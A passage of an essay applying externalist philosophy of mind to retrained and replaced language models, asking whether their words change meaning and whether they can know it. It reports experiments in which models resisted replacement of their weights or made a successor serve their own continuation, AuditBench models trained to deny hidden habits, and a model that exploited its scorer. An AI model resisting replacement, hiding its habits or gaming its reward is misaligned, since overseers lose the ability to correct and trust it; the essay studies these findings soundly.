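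*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) makes such changes easier to follow. It applies a fixed set of features, which other researchers had extracted from the original model, to the same model after fine-tuning on each of four tasks. Because the features are fixed, any difference in how they respond must come from the model and not from the measuring tool. Researchers could use the same approach to follow one word, such as "positive", through medical training.

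Earlier research also suggests that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has and seldom creates new ones, according to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports a consistent result for models that match images with text. The fine-tuned model kept most of its features and gave more weight to those useful for the task. But the training method penalised adding or removing features, so the result shows that developers can preserve most features if they try, but not whether fine-tuning does so without the penalty.

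For an externalist, even a perfect map of a model's features would not show whether its concepts had changed. In the model that moved from American to British cookery sites, the feature for chicory might respond to the same sentences as before, even if the word now applied to a different plant. Comparing features can show whether a model has gained or lost a way of sorting text, so it is good evidence about "consideration" but much weaker evidence about twin concepts.

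### Has the old sense gone, or is it only harder to reach?

Suppose a model trained on contracts now gives the legal sense of "consideration" whenever anyone asks about the word. It may have lost the everyday sense, or it may only have stopped giving that sense first. If it can still explain what it means to show consideration for one's neighbours, it has kept the everyday sense.

Evidence about forgetting in general suggests that a changed default is more common than a complete loss. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, examined nearly thirty combinations of models and further training. They gave each model the same questions before and after the training, counted those it got right the first time and wrong the second, and subtracted the number expected from guessing. Models trained further on code or mathematics showed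 low to moderate forgetting of general knowledge. Those trained on mathematics forgot more than the others, and larger models forgot less than smaller ones.

Some of that forgetting was only apparent. A model specialised in code might answer a question about who was president of the United States and then write a program. A few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. Harmon and colleagues therefore warn that a model that answers wrongly after training may still contain the knowledge but produce it less readily.

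The effect also depends on the kind of model. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) reports that after further training on writing about software, text-generating models, such as those behind chatbots, improved at general language tasks by 2.0% on average, while most BERT-type models, which analyse text rather than write it, got worse. One of these, a large version of ModernBERT, went from a slight gain to a large loss when the amount of training text rose by only 13%, from 2.9 to 3.3 billion tokens. If a word's meaning depended on the abilities these tasks measure, that meaning could change quite suddenly, and externalists who expect content to change slowly would have to explain why.

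Fine-tuned models also still rely on what they knew about words beforehand. *Do LLMs Really Adapt to Domains?* (2024) tested how well models sort terms from fields such as football, music and sweets into broader and narrower categories, first with the real terms and then with gibberish in their place. Fine-tuning improved the results on both versions, but a model trained on gibberish never did as well as the same model trained on the real terms. This suggests that fine-tuning builds on old meanings more than it replaces them.

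Engineers can also preserve what a model has already learned. The method in *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains* (2026) freezes the original weights and adds separate components, called experts, for each new field. Another component, the router, selects which expert handles each piece of text. This comes close to implementing the addition account of switching, because an engineer could point to the part of the model that handled "consideration" before the legal training and confirm that it was unchanged.

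That guarantee covers the weights but not how the model uses them. If the router sent a sentence about a considerate neighbour to the legal expert, the model might misread it even though it still had the everyday sense. The designers train the router to recognise which field a text comes from. Performance on general tasks fell when they left out this part of the training.

### One name, many models

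Replacement happens far more often than most kinds of fine-tuning and affects far more users. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 5 came out on 24 July 2026, and by early December Anthropic was recommending Opus 5.5 for most everyday work. Its Fable models followed one another even more quickly. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September (KNTS, *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1 with stronger coding and lower cache costs*, 2026), and by December Fable 5.2 had already succeeded it (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*). OpenAI has released models at a similar pace, according to 9to5Mac and Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*.

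| Older model | Successor | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | About three months (August to November 2025) |
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | About a month (November to December 2025) |
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra | Nearly two months (to September 2026) |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Less than three months (to September 2026) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | About three months at most |

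Someone who has used ChatGPT since the summer of 2025 has talked to a long series of models under one name, possibly without choosing any of them. 9to5Mac reports that GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default, and that Apple's 2025 software updates made the same change for questions that Siri passes to ChatGPT. A person who asked Siri about salad before and after the update might not have known that a different model was answering.

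The model answering a user can change from one question to the next. Anthropic's safety filters pass many queries about biology and cybersecurity from Fable 5.2 to an older Opus model. If a word had different meanings in the two models, a biologist could get answers in both senses within a minute. That would be too quick for a slow switch, and neither model would have changed, since both have fixed weights.

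Releasing a new model does not overwrite the old one either. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. The new model's release does not change what the old model's words mean, though whether the two count as the same thinker is a separate question.

A successor need not descend from the model it replaces. Cursor made Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, another developer's general model, first on text that was mostly code and then on programming tasks, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). So the same product name can come to refer to weights with a different history, as it did when Aloe moved from Llama to Qwen. OpenAI said it built GPT-6 Astra on advances in pre-training, among other things, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*.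 If OpenAI repeated pre-training from scratch, GPT-6 Astra relearned its whole vocabulary.

A successor model probably learned most of what it knows from the same writing as its predecessor. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* states that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on publicly available information up to July 2025. A model with a cutoff six months later could train on all of that information, plus whatever was published in those six months. Developers don't usually publish how much training text they reuse, but the books and websites that connect the word "chicory" to a plant hardly change in six months. If a word gets its reference from the people who wrote the training text, or from the main source of the information attached to the word, nearly every word should mean the same thing in the successor as in its predecessor.

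It is harder to say how similar two successive models are internally. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) adapts crosscoders to compare models that different companies trained independently, including a Llama and a Qwen model. The same technique could in principle compare GPT-5.6 with GPT-6 Astra, but it needs access to the internal states of both, which only OpenAI has. Even a large internal difference would not show that the two models' words differed in meaning, just as a difference between two people's brains does not show that they mean different things by "water".

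A word is most likely to differ in meaning between a model and its successor if its public use changed between their training cutoffs. "Superintelligence" is one of the few clear candidates. A model with a cutoff in the summer of 2026 learned the word almost entirely in its older sense. The training data for a model with text from 2027 will also include federal websites and press releases that use it in the executive order's sense. Those will be a small share of everything written about superintelligence, so the new model will probably default to the older sense but also know the official one. An official who asks whether her office uses any super intelligence might then get a different answer from the one she got in December 2026, and she might reasonably think the office had new software.

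## Does frequent retraining threaten a model's knowledge of its own thoughts?

An official who gets two different answers about super intelligence might ask the model which sense of the term it is using. By Ludlow's reasoning, a frequently retrained model may not know. His argument was about people, so the version below is a reconstruction for models.

1. Retraining often changes what a model's words are about.
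2. The model does not notice these changes.
3. So for any of its concepts, a changed version is a relevant alternative, even if that concept has stayed the same.
4. The model cannot rule out this alternative by examining itself.
5. Knowing what one is thinking requires ruling out relevant alternatives.
6. So the model does not know what it is thinking.

The first premise is doubtful because most words probably keep their meanings even though developers replace models every few months. The third premise has the same problem that arose with Biff's vocabulary, because a change in the meaning of "high risk" gives a model no reason to doubt what it means by "spoon".

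Burge's reply to the switching story counts against the fifth premise, and it works for models too, if they have thoughts at all. Suppose a model produces the sentence "I am now considering whether this client is high risk". "High risk" means the same in the report as in the thought, whatever it means at that moment, so a developer could retrain the model every hour without making such a report false. If a belief that could not easily have been false counts as knowledge, retraining doesn't threaten this kind of knowledge.

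As with people, that leaves most self-knowledge unprotected. A model's claim "I judged last week that this client was high risk" may be false if the meaning of "high risk" has changed since, though the model can be wrong about what it judged last week only if it existed then.

### Is there anyone to switch?

Oscar is the same man before and after his move. If a bank retrains its loan model in February, it is less clear whether the January and March checkpoints are one thinker whose concepts have changed or two thinkers with different concepts. If they are two, neither has switched, just as Ruth's daughter would not have switched by growing up in Philadelphia.

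Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five open models to give different accounts of what they are. For each account, they trained a copy of each model on 1,200 short dialogues that defined what "I" referred to and when it would stop existing. They excluded dialogues that expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgement, so the training didn't specify what a model should want.

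Their definitions also specify which changes each kind of self would survive, and this has consequences for slow switching:

| What "I" refers to | Does it survive retraining? | Could retraining switch its concepts? |
|---|---|---|
| One exact set of weights | No, the result is a different individual | No |
| One running process | It lasts only as long as the process | No, since the new weights run in a new process |
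| A model family, including successors | Yes | Yes |
| An objective | Yes, if the objective stays the same | Yes, except for the concepts that define the objective |
| A set of preferences | Yes, if the preferences stay the same | Yes, with a similar exception |

The exception matters for a model whose objective is to find high-risk clients. If retraining changes what "high risk" means, it also changes the objective, even though the bank would still describe it in the same words. A thinker that consisted of the old objective would then no longer exist, so it could not have switched.

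The model family is the clearest candidate for a traveller, but it is a strange one because it can be in two places at once. If an older and a newer member are both in use and mean different things by a word, the family has both concepts at the same time, even if each member has only one. This is closer to the addition account of switching than to the replacement account.

The training affected what the models chose in invented scenarios. When a maintainer proposed replacing a model's weights and deleting every copy of the old ones, models that identified with their weights refused 45 percentage points more often than the original models. Models that identified with their family refused less often than the originals, and became more protective only of the family as a whole. When asked to choose how to train a more capable successor, the originals made it follow the human operator 96% of the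 time, while models that identified with their family made it their own continuation 48% of the time.

The models were choosing between written options, and Hao and Ho take no position on whether models have experiences or a self. If anything, the results are a reason not to settle the question by asking the model. The original models said that an exact copy of their deployment was themselves in fewer than 1% of their answers. After 1,200 dialogues, the models that identified with their weights said so in 70%, although the relation between the two copies had not changed.

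Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that current language models have no lasting subject of thought. Different parts of one conversation may run in different data centres, and Zakharova finds no evidence of anything like the psychological continuity that connects a person's earlier and later thoughts. On this view, a model's use of "I" is like a fictional character's diary, which can read as introspective even though the character doesn't exist.

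Zakharova adds that someone who genuinely introspects on a state cannot be wrong about whose state it is. A person who feels a headache may be wrong about its cause but not about who has it. A model that describes itself from text could be describing another system, because the same text would support the same judgement about either.

If Zakharova is right, the argument's conclusion is true, but not because of retraining, since a model that was never retrained would lack self-knowledge too. The objection about data centres seems weaker than the one about continuity, because it isn't obvious that a thinker needs a single location. A practical problem remains either way. A bank may rely on one product, with one name and one store of notes, while the weights behind it are replaced several times. Mistakes about what the notes mean will do the same harm whether or not the model is a thinker.

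Ludlow could also answer that his argument does not require a completed switch. He thought that common switching threatens self-knowledge even in people whose concepts have stayed the same. A new checkpoint's self-knowledge might therefore be threatened because different user feedback last week would have given it different concepts. But if a thinker is one exact set of weights, different feedback would have produced a different thinker, not the same thinker with different concepts.

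### What fine-tuned models can report about their training

Suppose a model does survive retraining. Oscar had no way to notice his switch, but several experiments suggest that models can sometimes report what training did to them. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuned models could describe behaviour they had learned only from examples, without being trained to describe themselves. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*.

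In one experiment, researchers trained a model to prefer gambles, such as an even chance of a large reward over a smaller, certain one. They then asked it questions about itself, including whether it preferred risk or safety, and all its answers matched its training. A model trained to write insecure code described this behavior correctly in 85% of its answers. Models that had learned to trick someone into saying a particular word scored lower, at 56% and 66%.

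The first model may have reported a preference for risk without any introspection. A question about risk or safety is itself a choice between the two, and training had made the model choose risk. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced almost the whole effect by adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal state, so a single push towards risk may explain both the gambles and the answers. The pattern for gambling had almost nothing in common with the one for insecure code, and had little effect when the researchers applied it to the coding task. The models seem to have had a separate ability to report on each topic, rather than a general ability to report what training had done.

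Self-descriptions do at least follow changes in behaviour. *Looking Inward* (2024) describes models that learned to predict their own responses to hypothetical situations, and predicted them better than other models trained on the same data did. When the researchers changed how a model behaved, its predictions changed too.

Such reports may lag behind the changes they describe, however. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that models could learn to report their learned preferences accurately after sustained fine-tuning on decisions alone. As training went on, the preferences moved to earlier stages of the model's processing, which fits the idea that a model can report a preference only once it is available to the processes the model already uses to put things into words. A model might therefore act on a new preference for some time before it could describe it. If the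 same is true of concepts, a product like Composer, which gets new weights as often as every five hours, might be least able to report its most recent changes.

Researchers can also train models to report such changes. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made thousands of versions of a model, each of which brought up its own topic, such as American basketball, only when a message began with a secret code. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to any of these versions, to make the version name its topic. On a scale from 1 to 5, 100 versions of a small Qwen model that had not been used to train the adapter scored 4.76 with it attached, compared with 1.21 when the researchers just asked them what topic they had been trained on.

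A second experiment came closer to the situation of a traveller. Goel and colleagues trained each version on a hundred invented news stories that all expanded on one headline, such as one about a dragon boat race in Vancouver, without showing it the headline. With a new adapter, the Qwen versions reconstructed their headlines with an average score of 4.22. But the adapters for topics and headlines were almost useless at each other's tasks. Neither ability extended to the secret codes. Adapters trained to report the codes failed in all 100 tests with each of five models.

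Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, generalised the method by training one adapter on hundreds of models with many kinds of implanted behaviour. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have a troubling habit and have learned to deny it. An automated investigator that could use the adapter, and had ten guesses at each model, identified the habit 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Without an adapter, models in a separate test described their implanted behaviour less than 10% of the time, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

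The adapter was worse at reporting habits that the model already had when Shenoy and colleagues trained the adapter. The model described a habit implanted after that training in 22% or 26% of its answers, depending on the habit, but the figures fell to 8% and 10% when the habit was already present. This is a bad sign for detecting slow switches, because a switch that happened long ago is part of how the model now normally works.

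In another test, a model that had learned to exploit the system that scored its answers reported 16 of its 52 habits when given the adapter, but never mentioned the aim that connected them. A retrained loan model might similarly report that it had become stricter with large borrowers and more lenient with small ones, but not that "high risk" now meant something else. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the same kind of adapter to look for changes that researchers did not deliberately introduce, which would include most changes of meaning.

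These experiments all concerned behaviour, preferences or the subject matter of training. A change in meaning is harder to report because the report may use the word that changed. If someone asks the loan model whether it flags high-risk clients, it will answer yes both before and after the retraining, and both answers may be true. A question that avoids the term, such as whether it flags small loans that are likely to default, could reveal the difference. Researchers could probably train an adapter to report such changes, which show up in how the model sorts cases.

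A change like Biff's would not show up there, since a cookery model switched from American to British recipes might make the same remarks about chicory as before. But the experiment with headlines suggests that an adapter might get the model to report that it had been trained on British recipes. This is the sort of fact Oscar lacked, because he did not know where he had been living. A model's weights may keep traces of a switch that a person's introspection would miss.

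This probably isn't armchair self-knowledge. Researchers build the adapter separately by comparing many models, so using it is more like having a brain scan than reflecting. Knowing about the recipes would help only if the model also knew that the British use the name differently.

### Noticing an inserted concept

Other researchers have tested whether models can detect changes to their internal states while answering. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added the pattern representing a concept to a model's internal state and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sometimes detected the change and named the concept, but Lindsey called the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

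Training can improve performance on such tests. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that models with two or three billion weights already beat chance, and that training them to say which sentence the researchers had disturbed improved their performance. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, trained a small model to detect injected concepts with 100% accuracy and to name them with 84% accuracy. However, learning only to detect concepts did little to help a model name them, and neither kind of training much improved a model's ability to control its own concepts.

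Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that these tests measure introspection. They repeated Lindsey's experiment on three open models and added a condition in which they put something odd in the text but left the internal state alone. The models could not reliably distinguish odd text from an altered internal state. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting that something is unusual without inspecting their own states. They could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, which might do better.

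Singh and colleagues also argue that good performance would not be enough to show introspection. A model must use its internal states to decide whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. Strong introspection would require a separate process that monitors the one doing the task, and they think only evidence about the model's internal mechanisms could show that it has one. This is a high standard, and some philosophers think that people also know their own minds partly by inference. Still, the experiment with odd text is a good reason to doubt that the models were observing their own thoughts.

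According to Singh and colleagues, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found that models could detect that a concept had been injected without reliably identifying it, and tended to guess common words like "apple". Such a model would know that something had happened to its thoughts but would lack comparative knowledge of their content, as Oscar does in the switching story.

Even perfect detection of injected concepts would not help a model notice slow switching. An injected concept stands out because it doesn't fit with everything else the model is processing. After retraining, the new use of a word is the usual one, so there is nothing unusual to detect. The second and fourth premises are therefore too strong if they cover every change that training makes, but they look right for changes like Biff's.

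### A note about a bakery

The clearest risk is to a model's use of its own past judgements. Suppose a bank's AI agent keeps notes on clients. In January it uses "high risk" for clients who are likely to default. It reviews a bakery with a 40% chance of defaulting on a $2,000 loan and a haulage firm with a 3% chance of defaulting on a $400,000 loan. It stores the notes "Bakery: high risk" and "Haulage firm: low risk".

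In February the bank retrains the model on how much money its verdicts would have lost, much as the programmer did in Cappelen and Dever's example. The new checkpoint uses "high risk" for clients on whom the bank can expect to lose a lot. If a default costs the bank the whole loan, the expected loss is $800 on the bakery and $12,000 on the haulage firm, so the new checkpoint would have called the haulage firm "high risk", not the bakery. But in March it reads the notes instead of reviewing the clients again, so it warns the bank about the bakery and tells the bank not to worry about the haulage firm.

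The notes still mean what they meant in January. The March checkpoint has misread them, as someone might misread "bead" in an old text where it meant a prayer. It may also report, "I judged the bakery to be high risk." That report is false in the sense the checkpoint now gives those words, whoever "I" refers to.

Biff could make a similar mistake with a diary. If he wrote in Ohio that chicory was too bitter for him and reads the entry after fifteen years in London, he may take it to be about the plant that Londoners call chicory, when it is still about the plant called chicory in Ohio. But Biff may also remember the meal, and if Burge is right that memory preserves the content of past thoughts, his memory will be about the right plant even though he can't tell which plant that is. The agent has no such memory if all that remains of its January review is two words in a file.

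On Ludlow's early view, Biff's memory would not help, because its content depends on where he is when he recalls the meal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that by 2004 Ludlow had replaced this view with one on which a memory lasts through time and has different contents at different stages. Philosophers who think a notebook can be part of a person's mind might count the agent's notes as part of its memory. If they are, either of Ludlow's views has the odd implication that the bank's retraining changed what the file meant without anyone opening it. An auditor with a printout from January would surely say that it still meant what the January checkpoint had used it to mean. Burge's view of memory is more plausible, at least for written notes.

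It is harder to say what the March checkpoint means when it repeats that the bakery is high risk. Goldberg's default is that "high risk" has the new sense, which fits the checkpoint's current surroundings. But the checkpoint's only reason for the belief is the note, which supports the belief only in the old sense, and under Goldberg's guidelines that can override the default. If it does, the sentence might be true. The checkpoint would then make its mistake when it combined the sentence with a new rule that high-risk clients must offer security for their loans, because it would be using "high risk" in two senses in the same argument, as Suzy did with "billion".

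This change is not as harmless as the shifts in memory that Ludlow had in mind, because the same clients would be treated in opposite ways under the two senses. That also makes the mistake easier to discover than Biff's. If the bank had kept the old weights, it could give both clients' details to the January and March checkpoints and compare the verdicts. Biff can't consult his younger self, who couldn't have told the plants apart anyway.

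A more specific note would have prevented the trouble. If the agent had written that the bakery had a 40% chance of defaulting on a $2,000 loan, its successor could have worked out whether that counted as high risk in the new sense. Biff could similarly have pressed a leaf in his diary.

### Does it help to know about the retraining?

Unlike Oscar, a model can know that its makers may change it. It may have learned this from its instructions or from what people write about AI. Philosophers have usually thought that a traveller who learns of his switches is worse off, though this knowledge might help a model by giving it a reason to be careful with old notes.

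According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of Goldberg's arguments relies on the principle that someone does not know the content of her thought if she recognises more than one relevant interpretation of it and has no basis for choosing between them. Once Oscar learns that he has moved back and forth, he has two interpretations of "water" and cannot choose between them by reflection alone. Brueckner replied that Oscar still lacks only comparative knowledge, which externalists had already given up. Oscar's judgement about what he is thinking is still true, but it seems strained to say that he knows what he is thinking when he recognises two possibilities and has no idea which is right.

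How far this applies to a model depends on what it knows. If it knows only that the bank retrains it from time to time, it has no second interpretation of "high risk" to consider, so Goldberg's principle does not apply. If it also knows what the February retraining changed, it has two interpretations, but it can use the date on a note to choose between them. It is worst off if it knows that the phrase has had two senses but the note is undated. It then cannot tell by reflection alone which sense the note uses, and should review the client again or ask someone.

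It can still find out which sense it now uses by considering some cases. If it would call the haulage firm high risk and the bakery low risk, it is using the newer sense. People can test their own concepts the same way, by asking what they would say about an imagined example. The method works for "high risk" because the two senses sort clients differently and the model can tell which client is which. It would not work for Biff, who would call either plant chicory if someone served it to him under that name.

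A model might reason more broadly that any of its words could have changed meaning, since training adjusts all its weights at once. The philosopher Gary Ebbs has argued that such doubts undermine themselves. To explain why she might not know what she means by "water", a sceptic has to say what "water" would mean on Earth and on Twin Earth. But if she doesn't know what her own words mean, she isn't justified in accepting her explanation. Brueckner disputed this, partly by arguing that the sceptic can recognise that some of her premises are true without knowing exactly what they mean.

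Whoever is right about the general case, a model can doubt what it means by "high risk" without running into this problem, because it can state both senses in other words, such as "likely to default" and "likely to lose the bank a lot of money". If it doubted all its words at once, it would have none left to describe the alternatives. So regular retraining alone gives a model little reason to doubt what it is thinking, but knowing which words have changed meaning gives it a good reason to check how it reads its old notes. The bank may not have that information, because fine-tuning can change a model in ways that its developers do not expect. Shenoy and colleagues developed their adapters partly for this reason.
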